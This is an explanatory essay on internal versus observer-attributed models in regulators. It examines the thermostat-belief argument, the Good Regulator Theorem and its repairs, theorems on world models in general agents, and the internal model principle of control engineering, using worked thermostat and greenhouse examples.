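# Internal models in regulating systems and models attributed by observers

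## The thermostat puzzle and two meanings of "having a model"

A regulator is a system whose actions keep some quantity within a chosen range despite disturbances. A thermostat regulates the temperature of a room, and a mammal's body regulates the temperature of its blood. Engineers, biologists and philosophers often explain this success by saying that the regulator "has a model" of its surroundings. The phrase can refer to an *internal model*, a structure inside the system that corresponds to something outside it and helps produce the system's behaviour, though what else a structure needs to count as one is disputed. It can also refer to an *attributed model*, a description of the system's beliefs and goals that an observer uses to predict or explain what the system does.

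On the face of it, an internal model exists whether or not anyone is watching, while an attributed model belongs to the observer who uses it to make predictions. Because "having a model" can refer to either, writers easily shift from one meaning to the other, which can make it seem that mathematics has proved that thermostats have beliefs. The thermostat is a good test case because anyone can understand all of its workings.

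### How an on-off thermostat works

Take a thermostat with its dial at 20 °C. It switches the heater on when the room falls below 19.5 °C and off when the room rises above 20.5 °C. In many older devices the working part is a bimetallic strip, a sandwich of two metals that expand at different rates, so that the strip bends one way as it warms and the other way as it cools. Bending far enough one way closes an electrical contact, and bending far enough the other way opens it. With T for the room's temperature and u for the heater (1 for on, 0 for off), the whole rule takes three lines:

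- if T < 19.5, u becomes 1;
- if T > 20.5, u becomes 0;
- otherwise u stays as it was.

The last line gives the device one bit of memory. At 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last. Engineers call this dependence on history "hysteresis", and they want it here because a single threshold at 20 °C would make the heater switch on and off frequently.

Suppose now that the room loses half a degree an hour and that the heater, while it runs, adds two and a half. The room takes two hours to drift down from 20.5 °C to 19.5 °C and half an hour to climb back, so the heater runs a fifth of the time. Then somebody leaves a window ajar and the loss doubles to one degree an hour. The drift down now takes one hour and the climb forty minutes, which means that the heater runs two fifths of the time, and the temperature stays inside the same one-degree band. Nothing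 in the device registers the window. It responds to the temperature alone, and the extra heating follows. (If the loss ever exceeded two and a half degrees an hour, the heater would run without a break and the room would get colder anyway, so a regulator is only ever good for some range of disturbances.)

Control engineers call the room the *plant*, meaning the thing being regulated. The draught from the window is a *disturbance*. The weather outside is a source of disturbances and so belongs to the *exosystem*, which also includes the source of any target the regulator has to follow. The arrangement works by *feedback*, since the heater changes the temperature and the temperature determines what the heater does next. The *good set* consists of the states that count as successful regulation. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it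 with a thermostat that should keep its surroundings between 19 °C and 25 °C. The device above does this, but a greenhouse owner who needed 30 °C would call the same device a failure. For this reason, Virgo and colleagues treat the good set as something an observer brings to the system rather than as one of its physical properties.

In philosophy, a *representation* is a state that stands for something else and can do so rightly or wrongly, and its *content* is what it represents that thing as being. The bend of the strip might be one such state. If somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat, the strip warms, the heater stays off and the room cools. One could describe the bend as a false representation with the content "the room is warm". One could equally describe the same physical process as a piece of metal responding correctly to its own temperature, which no longer matches the room's.

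Beliefs have content in a fairly demanding sense. Philosophers usually treat a belief as an attitude that somebody takes towards a proposition, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. If one person hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and another doubts it, they have different attitudes towards the same proposition. Someone who says a thermostat believes the room is too cold is treating the thermostat as a subject that takes the attitude of belief towards the proposition that the room is too cold.

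### The argument that thermostats have beliefs

The puzzle is easiest to see as an argument in four steps:

1. Every good regulator has a model of what it regulates.
2. Whatever has a model of a thing has beliefs about it.
3. A thermostat is a good regulator of the room's temperature.
4. So a thermostat has beliefs about the room.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning throughout the argument. The first premise is almost identical to the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. But Conant and Ashby used "model" to mean only a mapping from events in the regulated system to events in the regulator, and they proved only that the simplest of the optimal regulators has one. For the thermostat, such a mapping would pair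 a cold room with "heater on" and a hot room with "heater off". Between the thresholds, the heater can be on or off at the same temperature, so the mapping is proper only if the events in the room include which threshold the temperature crossed last.

The second premise sounds right when "has a model" describes a person, who already has beliefs. A homeowner with a model of how her house heats up believes, for instance, that the north bedroom cools first. But the argument equivocates. It looks valid only because it uses "has a model" in two senses. If the phrase refers to a mapping throughout, nothing supports the step from models to beliefs, since a strip of metal can pair cold rooms with a closed switch. If it refers to having beliefs throughout, that step is true by definition, but the opening premise is no longer what Conant and Ashby proved.

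The meaning of "good" also changes. In the third premise it means something like "good enough for a living room". Conant and Ashby measured success by how little the outcomes vary. They ranked regulators that act only after an error occurs, as a thermostat does, below regulators that sense the cause of the disturbance directly.

Proving the opening premise in the sense that involves beliefs might repair the argument, and Virgo and colleagues come close to doing so. They distinguish "being a model", which roughly means behaving like a simplified copy of the thing modelled, from "having a model", which means that an observer can assign belief states to the system's internal states in a way that stays consistent as the system takes in new input. They borrow these terms from the neuroscientists Seth and Tsakiris, and they prove that every good regulator has a model in the second sense. With their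 result as its premise, the argument does reach a conclusion about beliefs and thermostats, but only the much weaker one that an observer can consistently interpret the thermostat as having beliefs about its environment. Virgo and colleagues add that the model may be trivial, and that another observer might attribute different beliefs to the same system.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave the most famous defence of the thermostat's beliefs. He started from the observer rather than the four steps. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he described a thermostat much like the one above, with thresholds one degree either side of the setting, and ascribed to it exactly three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also gave it one goal, that the room should be OK. He argued that ascribing beliefs to a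 machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict or repair the machine. He conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that he did so partly to be provocative.

McCarthy's remark about the thermostat worked as a joke. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science* that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, the philosopher John Searle called it his "all-time favourite" among exaggerated claims on behalf of the computer. But McCarthy claimed less than the joke suggests. He saw no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", and he wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its".

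### The reverse slip

The opposite confusion, which this report calls the reverse slip, occurs when someone finds that she can predict a system by assigning beliefs to it and concludes that the system stores those beliefs inside it.

Explaining a thermostat in terms of beliefs and desires goes wrong because the explanation includes a thought that matches no part of the device. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett spells out such an explanation for a thermostat that closes its switch at midday: it perceived a temperature under 65 degrees, desired a temperature of 65, and had a thought about what closing the switch would do. Someone who opened the casing might accept the strip as the perception and the dial as the desire, but would find no part that could be the thought. The wiring simply runs from the switch to the heater, so closing the switch turns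 on the heater.

McCarthy's three beliefs raise a similar difficulty, since the switch has only two positions. "The room is OK" has no position of its own, because at 20 °C the switch may be open or closed. To find a physical counterpart for that belief, an observer has to sort the strip's many degrees of bend into three ranges, using the list of beliefs to decide where to draw the lines. McCarthy noted that the ascribed beliefs stay more constant across the class of possible thermostats than the mechanisms that measure and represent temperature do. That constancy makes the ascription convenient but also makes it poor evidence about any particular mechanism, since the same three beliefs fit a bent strip and a digital sensor equally well.

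Careful observers also disagree about which beliefs a thermostat has. In McCarthy's account, it has no belief about whether the heat is on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), was willing for the sake of argument to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the boiler is on. It seems more natural to say that each described the thermostat for his own purpose than that one of them miscounted the beliefs stored inside it.

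The slip is far more tempting with people. Dennett's explanation was that speakers repeatedly have to put into definite words convictions that were less definite before, so it comes to seem obvious that beliefs are rather like sentences in the head. His example of this forced precision is a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "How many?" Dennett thought that some version of the idea would probably turn out to be true of human brains, but he insisted that it was a separate empirical claim. He considered it secure that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in what people do. A person can accept this and still doubt that a second pattern of roughly the same shape, inside the brain, produces the first.

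Some accounts of belief rule out the slip. On the dispositional account that Eric Schwitzgebel defends in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), believing that the fridge holds beer means having the dispositions typical of someone who believes it, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer and feeling surprise on finding none. A person may well have these dispositions because of some stored record, but believing consists in having the dispositions. A thermostat does poorly by this standard too, since it has very few of them and presumably never feels surprise.

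### Three positions on how the two kinds of model relate

This leaves open how internal and attributed models are related. The three main positions can be called the separation view, the attribution-first view and the representation-first view.

On the separation view, internal and attributed models are different things that happen to share a name. *Models, Beliefs, and Agents*, a short online synthesis of several essays on control and belief, holds that an agent must contain an internal model but need not have beliefs, which are part of an observer's account of the agent. An immune system, in one of its examples, models pathogens without believing anything about them. A defender of this view can accept that every good regulator has a model but reject the thermostat argument's step from models to beliefs. A companion summary, *The Symmetry of Belief* (2025), treats human beliefs as interpretations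 too, though the separation view does not require this. The weak point of the synthesis is its account of internal models. It bases the claim that an agent must contain one on Conant and Ashby's theorem, which allows for regulators that are not models and are equally successful, only needlessly complicated. It also counts a thermostat's mapping from temperature readings to actions as an internal model. If that mapping is enough, it is hard to think of a control device that lacks a model. This is the *triviality worry*, the objection that a definition of "model" is so loose that nearly everything satisfies it.

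On the attribution-first view, an observer first finds that she can predict a system's behaviour by taking what Dennett called the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. She interprets some of its internal states as representations only after that. What makes an internal feature a representation, Dennett wrote, "could only be its role in regulating the behavior of an intentional system", meaning a system whose behaviour the stance reliably predicts. A proponent of this view can accept that the thermostat has beliefs of a very thin kind, but will say that the four-step argument runs backwards. It infers beliefs from an internal model, whereas on this view the internal state counts as a representation only because of the attribution. Dennett held that an observer is free to take up the stance or leave it, but that how well it then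 works is an objective fact. Virgo and colleagues similarly say that the observer chooses their interpretations, but that the patterns that make these possible are real.

The representation-first view reverses this order. Internal representations exist and function before anyone interprets them, and an observer who attributes a belief is guessing about them. Dennett, who did not share the view, compared asking whether someone has a belief, on this view, to asking whether a person has a particular virus, since there is an internal fact of the matter that outsiders can often guess very reliably. Schwitzgebel, another opponent, judges in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that representationalism, the theory of belief behind this position, is probably the dominant one in recent academic philosophy. Its defenders can agree that whatever has a genuine inner model, with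 content and the right role in guiding action, has beliefs. They will still ask whether the bend of a metal strip is a representation at all, and a mapping from rooms to switch positions will not persuade them that it is.

Two thermostats could switch at exactly the same moments in every circumstance anyone could arrange, yet work differently inside. Suppose one contains a bimetallic strip, and the other contains a chip that stores figures for the walls' insulation and the heater's output and uses them to compute how the temperature will change. On the separation view, the two differ in their internal models, but an observer may attribute the same beliefs to both. On the representation-first view, the chip may have beliefs about the walls that the strip lacks, even though no behavioural test could reveal the difference. By Dennett's criterion, both devices have the same claim to belief, because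 the criterion depends only on how well the intentional stance predicts what a system does. Dennett argued that a system that responded to as many features of its surroundings as a person does would face severe constraints on its internal structure, so he would have said that such pairs become very hard to build as behaviour grows richer.

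## Must a good regulator contain a model?

Dennett expected rich behaviour to constrain what goes on inside a system. Several theorems are attempts to prove something similar about regulators, assuming little more than that the regulators succeed. The oldest, by Conant and Ashby, underlies the first premise of the thermostat argument. It proves much less than they claimed. They wanted to show that making a model is necessary for regulation, not merely useful, and they concluded that nobody could any longer question whether the brain models its environment, because "it must".

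### What Conant and Ashby proved

In the theorem, S stands for the events in the system to be regulated, R for the regulator's responses, and Z for the outcomes. A fixed function ψ gives the outcome of each response and event, so that z = ψ(r, s). The events in S occur at random with fixed probabilities. The conditional probabilities p(R|S) describe the regulator by giving its probability of making each response to each event.

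The measure of success is the entropy of the outcomes:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is zero bits if the same outcome always occurs and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. Conant and Ashby also considered measuring whether the outcome falls in a good set, or how small the typical error is. They preferred entropy because it works even when an observer can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. For them, an *optimal* regulator makes H(Z) as low as ψ and the probabilities of S allow.

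Simplicity is the tie-breaker among optimal regulators. The simplest ones never randomise, so they meet each event in S with one fixed response. The theorem then states that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are related to the events in S by a mapping h from S to R, so anyone who knows the event can work out the response. The regulator is a "model" only in the sense that its responses are a function of the events in S.

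The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes meets the same event s with response r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂.
2. Shift a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the likelier of the two outcomes likelier still. Making two probabilities more unequal while their sum stays the same always lowers the entropy.
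3. The regulator was therefore not optimal after all, which contradicts the assumption. So all the responses that an optimal regulator makes to a given event must lead to the same outcome.
4. For each event, pick one of those responses and make it every time. The outcomes stay the same, so the regulator is still optimal, and its responses are now a function of S.

These steps don't require the regulator to predict, store or represent anything. Conant and Ashby knew that their definition of "model" was a choice. They considered a series of candidates, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might seem to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title. Yet they wrote in their abstract that the regulator must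 be "isomorphic" with the system. That word usually implies a one-to-one match, whereas a function can send many different events to the same response.

### A greenhouse with four kinds of weather

Suppose a greenhouse controller can either open the vents (a) or run the heater (b), and four kinds of weather are equally likely. The table shows whether the temperature inside stays in range.

| Weather | Open the vents (a) | Run the heater (b) |
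|---|---|---|
| Bright sun | In range | Out of range |
| Warm wind | In range | Out of range |
| Frost | Out of range | In range |
| Mild cloud | In range | In range |

A controller that always opens the vents keeps the temperature in range three quarters of the time. The entropy of its outcomes is 0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25), or about 0.81 bits. The best controller runs the heater in frost and opens the vents in sun and wind. The temperature then always stays in range, whatever the controller does under mild cloud, so the entropy is zero.

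This example illustrates the second step of the proof. Suppose a controller acts correctly except in bright sun, when it tosses a coin to decide whether to open the vents. The temperature leaves the range one time in eight, and the entropy is about 0.54 bits. Biasing the coin towards opening the vents lowers the entropy, which reaches zero when the controller always opens them in bright sun.

If the controller instead tosses its coin under mild cloud, both responses keep the temperature in range, so the entropy stays at zero and the controller is still optimal. But its response is no longer a function of the weather, since the vents may or may not open under the same cloudy sky. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the controller is therefore not a model, even though it regulates perfectly.

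Virgo and colleagues criticise the theorem for leaving out such needlessly complicated regulators despite the word "every" in its title. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* states the logic precisely: if a system has any good regulator, it has at least one whose responses are a function of S.

Thobani also doubts that "simplest" is the right word. The measure of complexity here is H(R|S), the randomness left in the response once the event is known. It is a quarter of a bit for the controller that tosses a coin under mild cloud, and zero for one that does not. But a device with no noise in its responses can be harder to build than one with a little noise. A cheap relay that sometimes sticks in mild weather, when sticking does no harm, would count as more complex than a precision relay that never sticks.

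### Models of nothing and reliable failures

Suppose the owner moves the greenhouse to a climate without frost. Open vents now work in all weather, so the owner can replace the controller with a brick that wedges them open. The brick's response is a constant function of the weather, because the vents are open whatever the weather is. The brick is therefore a model of the weather in Conant and Ashby's sense, yet nobody could learn anything about the weather by inspecting the brick. Thobani makes the same point with a golf green sloped so that every putt goes in.

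This is the plainest form of the triviality worry, and defenders of the theorem can say little in reply. They could insist that the mapping be one-to-one, but then the best controller in the original greenhouse would also fail the test, since it treats sun and wind alike. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, a tutorial by Alfred Harwood, concludes that the result is a neat fact about random variables and entropy that reveals little about models. The most generous reading Harwood can offer is that a fixed dependence on the system is necessary for modelling it but not sufficient.

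Low entropy is also a poor measure of success. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote an earlier primer on the theorem, of a thermostat that holds a room at 350 °F (about 177 °C) with near certainty. The temperature's entropy is close to zero, so the thermostat counts as an excellent regulator, though it would kill anyone in the room. In the greenhouse example, a controller that runs the heater in sun and wind and opens the vents in frost fails in three of the four kinds of weather. Its outcomes have an entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as those of the controller that always opens the vents and succeeds in three of the four.

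Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion, in defence of entropy, that Conant and Ashby may have considered holding the outcome steady the hard part and left the user to choose where to hold it. That is often true in engineering. One could also require every outcome to fall in the good set, instead of requiring low entropy. A version of the theorem survives this change, because one can still pick a single successful response to each event, but "model" means as little as it did before.

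The proof is also hard to apply to thermostats because it lets the regulator respond directly to S, which here is a disturbance such as an open window or a cold night. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's tutorial, objected that a room thermostat senses the outcome Z, the temperature, and has no access to S. Harwood replied that one can unroll the feedback loop into a series of time steps. Kennaway answered that even then each response depends on the previous temperature and not on the disturbance.

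Conant and Ashby claimed that their theorem applies equally to regulators that work by feedback. But the second step of the proof assumes that a regulator can change its response to one event without changing its other responses. If an open window and a cold night both produce a reading of 19 °C, a thermostat cannot respond to them differently. So it is doubtful whether the theorem covers the device in the thermostat argument, and if it does, it establishes only a mapping of the kind a brick also has.

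### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, set out to find conditions under which a regulator must build a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Making a model usually involves reconstructing the values of the system's variables, but a regulator's responses can depend on those values without the regulator reconstructing them.

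One way to strengthen the theorem is to hide part of S from the regulator. In an intermediate version by Wentworth, the regulator receives only an imperfect clue, X. Harwood's follow-up, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, also allows chance to affect the outcome. An ideal regulator's response then depends on the *posterior*, the probability of each possible state of S given the clue. But a device can still do its job by following a fixed rule that maps clues to responses, without calculating or storing the posterior.

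Wentworth's main idea is that an information bottleneck can force a regulator to use a model. The regulator receives a clue, X, and stores something in a memory, M, before it receives a second input, Y, which determines its task. It no longer has access to X at that point, so it must choose its response using only M and Y.

The greenhouse shows why the order matters. Suppose the controller reads its weather sensors at dawn, then loses its connection to them, and learns at noon which crop is in the greenhouse. If the crop were always tomatoes, with the needs described in the table above, the controller could store the same symbol for bright sun and warm wind, since both require open vents. But if the crop might instead be ferns, which need open vents in the sun and closed vents in a drying wind, the memory has to distinguish sun from wind. With enough possible crops, every pair of weather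 conditions will require different responses for at least one crop, so the memory has to distinguish all four conditions. If the sensors are unreliable, the memory also has to preserve probabilities, because a 60 per cent chance of wind and a 90 per cent chance may require different responses for some crop.

If two clues lead to the same posterior, the same responses are best after either one, so a memory that holds nothing superfluous stores them as the same state. An optimal regulator must store them as different states if they lead to different posteriors and some possible task has different best responses to those posteriors. When the tasks are varied enough that this is true for every pair of posteriors, the states of the smallest sufficient memory correspond one to one with the posteriors.

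"Model" has a much stronger meaning here than in Conant and Ashby's theorem. The regulator, unlike a brick, has a physical memory that corresponds to something outside it, and its responses depend on that memory. The result also comes closer than their theorem to justifying talk of beliefs, since the memory carries information about how likely each state is, persists after the evidence has gone, and guides action on tasks the regulator has not yet received. The memory can also mislead the regulator, for example when a faulty sensor at dawn leaves a record that makes sun seem more likely on a frosty day.

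However, the match is only one to one, so the memory could consist of arbitrary labels, one for each posterior, and contain nothing that looks like a probability. The argument also covers only regulators that are both optimal and free of superfluous memory, which few real systems are. It doesn't apply to a household thermostat either, because the thermostat's task is set from the start and it responds to the present temperature, so it doesn't need to store information for later.

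### World models in the policies of general agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that need not meet the ideal of optimal regulation, only be measurably good at reaching many different goals. The paper addresses an old dispute in artificial intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without any internal representation of the world. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that this cannot be true of sufficiently general agents.

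Their theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The probability of each next state must depend only on the present state and the agent's action, and must not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions and be able to get from any state to any other.

In the theorem, an agent is a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action given a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and can include alternatives. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for instance, its chance of success must be at least 90 per cent of the best possible.

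A *world model* is a table of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, that is, of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy fully determines such a table. The error in each estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof describes a way to recover the estimates by giving the agent specific goals. For a transition with probability p, each goal offers two alternatives. The agent can start with action a and then bring about the transition at most k times in N attempts, or it can start with a different action, b, and then bring it about more than k times. Its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing. The test is repeated for every k from 0 to N. A perfect agent pursues "more than k" while k is small and switches to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of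 successes, which is close to pN. Dividing the switching point by N gives an estimate of p.

If p is 0.3 and N is 100, for example, a perfect agent pursues "more than k" up to k = 29 and "at most k" from k = 30 onwards, so the estimate is 0.30. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its competence limits the error in the estimate. A goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, so the depth here is 201. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048 at that depth and about 0.015 at depth 2,001. Even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model in its policy if the bound on its failures holds for deep enough goals.

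The guarantee is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of one in a thousand, the error bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability. A competent agent may therefore have learned nothing about such transitions.

The theorem also does not cover short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues prove that when an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach immediately after its first action, its policy puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action gives the best chance, and the same action can be best under many different sets of probabilities. The theorem does not apply to a thermostat either, because a thermostat is not competent at a wide range of long sequences of sub-goals. As in Wentworth's repair, the result depends on the variety of tasks, and regulating one quantity involves very little variety.

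Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents that violate the theorem's assumptions. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on increasing amounts of experience in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals. This suggests that the result does not depend on the exact assumptions, though an environment with 20 states is very small. The original theorem also assumes full observation and an agent that never randomises. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), goes beyond both restrictions, according to its title.

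In this theorem, an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that somebody can calculate the model from the agent's choices. Since the agent's inner workings produce those choices, the information must be somewhere in them, but it need not be a table of probabilities or anything the agent consults. An immense list of the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem just as well as a system that simulates the future and plans. Two agents with identical policies contain the same world model by this standard, however different they are inside. Richens and colleagues claim that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning, and they decline to draw conclusions about what the agent knows.

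Still, the result is about more than how an observer chooses to describe an agent. Richens and colleagues contrast it with *representation theorems*, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, which show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if they had particular beliefs and desires. An observer may be able to fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing about its environment. Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the true probabilities, within a known margin, so two observers who apply it to the same agent will get the same answer.

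However, the procedure recovers the true probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs, which can be false. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that comes closer to recovering beliefs. It assumes that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The procedure then returns the agent's model, including its errors. Because the variant assumes that the agent has a model, it can tell an observer what the model is like but cannot show that the agent has one.

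### Ruffini's shared information

Ruffini (2026), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, tries to assume even less, using a single run of a single system and making no assumptions about how likely the disturbances are. He treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps and produce a readout x, such as a log of the room's temperature.

His measure of success is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. A log that repeats "20 °C" a thousand times has a very short program, while an erratic log needs a program about as long as the log itself. A regulator is good if switching it on makes the readout simpler. The size of the improvement is the gap

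Δ = K(readout with the regulator off) − K(readout with it on)

In Ruffini's sense, a regulator R contains a model of the world W if the two share information, even if R contains no copy of anything. The shared information is M = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R), the number of bits saved by describing the two together instead of separately. If M is greater than zero, knowing the regulator makes the world shorter to describe.

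Ruffini's main theorem bounds the probability that a particular pair (W, R) lies behind the readout:

P(W, R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

Here C is a constant, and the probability also takes into account how complex the readout is with the regulator off. The derivation uses the convention that each extra bit of program length halves a program's probability. Given x, the probability of a pair is then about 2^(K(x) − K(W, R)). By the definition of M, K(W, R) equals K(W) + K(R) − M. K(W) cannot be much smaller than the complexity of the unregulated readout, because running the program W with the regulator off produces that readout. Combining these and dropping a factor that depends on K(R) gives the bound. For example, if the gap is 20 bits and W and R share only 5 bits of information, the probability of the pair is at most C/32,768.

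Ruffini concludes that a large gap makes it exponentially unlikely that the regulator shares little information with the world, but this does not follow from the bound. He mentions that a sharper version includes the factor he dropped, 2^(−K(R)). A regulator cannot share more information than it contains, so M is at most K(R), apart from small corrections. With the factor restored, the probability of every pair is at most about C × 2^(−Δ), so a large gap makes each particular pair improbable, whether its members share a lot of information or hardly any.

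A large gap does not guarantee much shared information. For example, suppose a machine rattles unpredictably until a brick falls on its off button. The log of its vibrations goes from extremely complex to completely flat, so the gap can be arbitrarily large, but the brick shares almost no information with the pattern of the rattle. Any particular machine like this is improbable because its pattern takes many bits to specify. But there are correspondingly many such machines, and Ruffini's theorem bounds each machine's probability separately, not their combined probability. A large gap is better evidence of shared information when an investigator can rule out anything like an off button.

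No program can compute K(x) for every x, so Ruffini suggests approximating it by running the readouts through an ordinary compression program and comparing the lengths of the compressed files. He warns that the test provides little evidence if the unregulated readout is already simple.

Ruffini applies his definition to an ordinary on-off thermostat and concludes that it carries a very compressed model of the room and its surroundings, since its rule reflects, for example, that heating raises the temperature. He adds that it fails the stricter standard of the internal model principle, a theorem of control engineering about what exact regulation requires. Whether the thermostat has a model therefore depends on which technical definition is used.

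Shared information alone cannot justify talk of beliefs, because it is symmetrical. A room shares as much information with its thermostat as the thermostat shares with the room, yet nobody would infer that the room has beliefs about the thermostat. For much of the paper, Ruffini describes the regulator only as behaving "as if" it had an objective and a planner, and denies that this reveals its mechanism. But he concludes that a successful regulator probably "uses a model of the regulated system", which is a claim about mechanism. To support it, someone would have to look inside the regulator, or interfere with it, to find out whether the information it shares with the world affects what it does.

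## Internal models in control engineering

The internal model principle, a theorem in control engineering, sets a stricter standard for what a regulator must contain than shared information does. Francis and Wonham published it in 1976 in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. It applies to linear systems, in which effects add up and doubling a cause doubles its effect. If a controller in such a system completely removes a lasting disturbance, and still does so after small changes in the plant, it must contain a copy of the dynamics that generate the disturbance. This copy reproduces the rule by which the disturbance changes over time, but it need not resemble the plant or the physical source of the disturbance.

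### Cancelling a constant disturbance

Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is above its target temperature, u the effect of the heating or cooling, and d a disturbance such as sunlight through a window. Suppose that, with time in hours,

dx/dt = −x + u + d

The term −x means that an undisturbed room drifts back to the target by itself. If the sun adds a constant one degree an hour (d = 1) and there is no controller, the room settles at x = 1, one degree too warm.

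*Proportional control* makes the response proportional to the present error. With u = −9x, the equation becomes dx/dt = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. It cannot settle at zero, because with no error the controller would do nothing and the sun would warm the room again. With u = −kx, the remaining error is 1/(1 + k), so a larger k shrinks the error but never removes it.

*Integral control* adds up the error over time and responds to the total:

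u = −z, dz/dt = x

The total z grows while the room is too warm, falls while it is too cold, and stays constant only when x is zero, so the system can settle only at x = 0 and z = 1. The room warms by about 0.55 degrees in the first 1.2 hours, and z overshoots to about 1.16 before settling. If d were 2, z would settle at 2.

Once the system has settled, the controller receives an error of zero and still cools the room by one degree an hour. A University of Liège glossary entry, *INTEGRAL CONTROL*, notes that people often call integral control the "memory" of a controller. In Francis and Wonham's sense, though, the internal model is the integrator rather than the number it holds. When x is zero, the integrator obeys dz/dt = 0, which is the same equation that a constant disturbance obeys, dd/dt = 0. The designer gives the controller the ability to hold a constant, and the controller reaches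 the value 1 by accumulating past errors.

### Why a sine wave needs an oscillator

If the sunlight varies as d = sin t, the integral controller makes the temperature swing by one degree either side of the target, compared with 0.71 degrees without a controller. An integrator's output stays constant while the error is zero, so the controller cannot keep the error at zero when the disturbance is a wave.

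A controller with two internal variables, p and q, can do so:

dp/dt = q + x, dq/dt = −p, u = −p

When x is zero, these are the equations of an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance. While x is not zero, the error adjusts the size and timing of the oscillation until p equals sin t and cancels the disturbance. The designer has to get the frequency right in advance. If the disturbance oscillates 10 per cent faster than the controller, an error with an amplitude of about 0.23 remains.

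| Controller | Error left by d = 1 | Amplitude of error left by d = sin t |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.71 |
| Proportional (u = −9x) | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Integral | 0 | 1 |
| Oscillator | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who expects both disturbances needs an integrator and an oscillator. The proportional controller contains neither, but it still does far better than a controller with the wrong internal model. The principle concerns removing errors completely, and much useful regulation only reduces them.

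### Why the copy is necessary

Suppose that x has reached zero and stays there. Then dx/dt is also zero, and the equation for the room reduces to u = −d. The controller's output must therefore cancel the disturbance exactly at every moment. Since the controller's only input, the error, is zero, something inside the controller must be able to generate that output by itself.

*Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (Sontag, 2003) gives a short algebraic version for linear systems. Let s stand for "differentiate". The effect of the disturbance on the error is then a ratio of polynomials, P(s)/Q(s), which for the integral controller is s/(s² + s + 1). Differentiating a constant once gives zero, and so does applying s² + 1 to sin t. If some polynomial π(s) turns every disturbance in a class into zero, and none of the disturbances fades away by itself, the error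 can vanish for all of them only if π is a factor of P.

Dividing Q by P gives Q = AP + B, so an analyst who knows only the relation between disturbance and error can redraw the system as a loop whose feedback path is B/P. Since π is a factor of P, the feedback path contains a generator of the disturbances. In the integral example, Q = (s + 1)s + 1, so B/P is 1/s, which represents the controller's integrator.

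Without the requirement about small changes in the plant, a controller could achieve zero error with no integrator. It could measure d directly with a light sensor and set u = −d. But if the cooling unit delivers only 90 per cent of the intended effect, this controller leaves an error of 0.1. Under integral control, the error still goes to zero, and z settles at about 1.11 instead of 1. Wonham (2018) accordingly divides the principle into two assertions. Perfect regulation by error feedback implies an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives changes in the plant implies both error feedback and an internal model.

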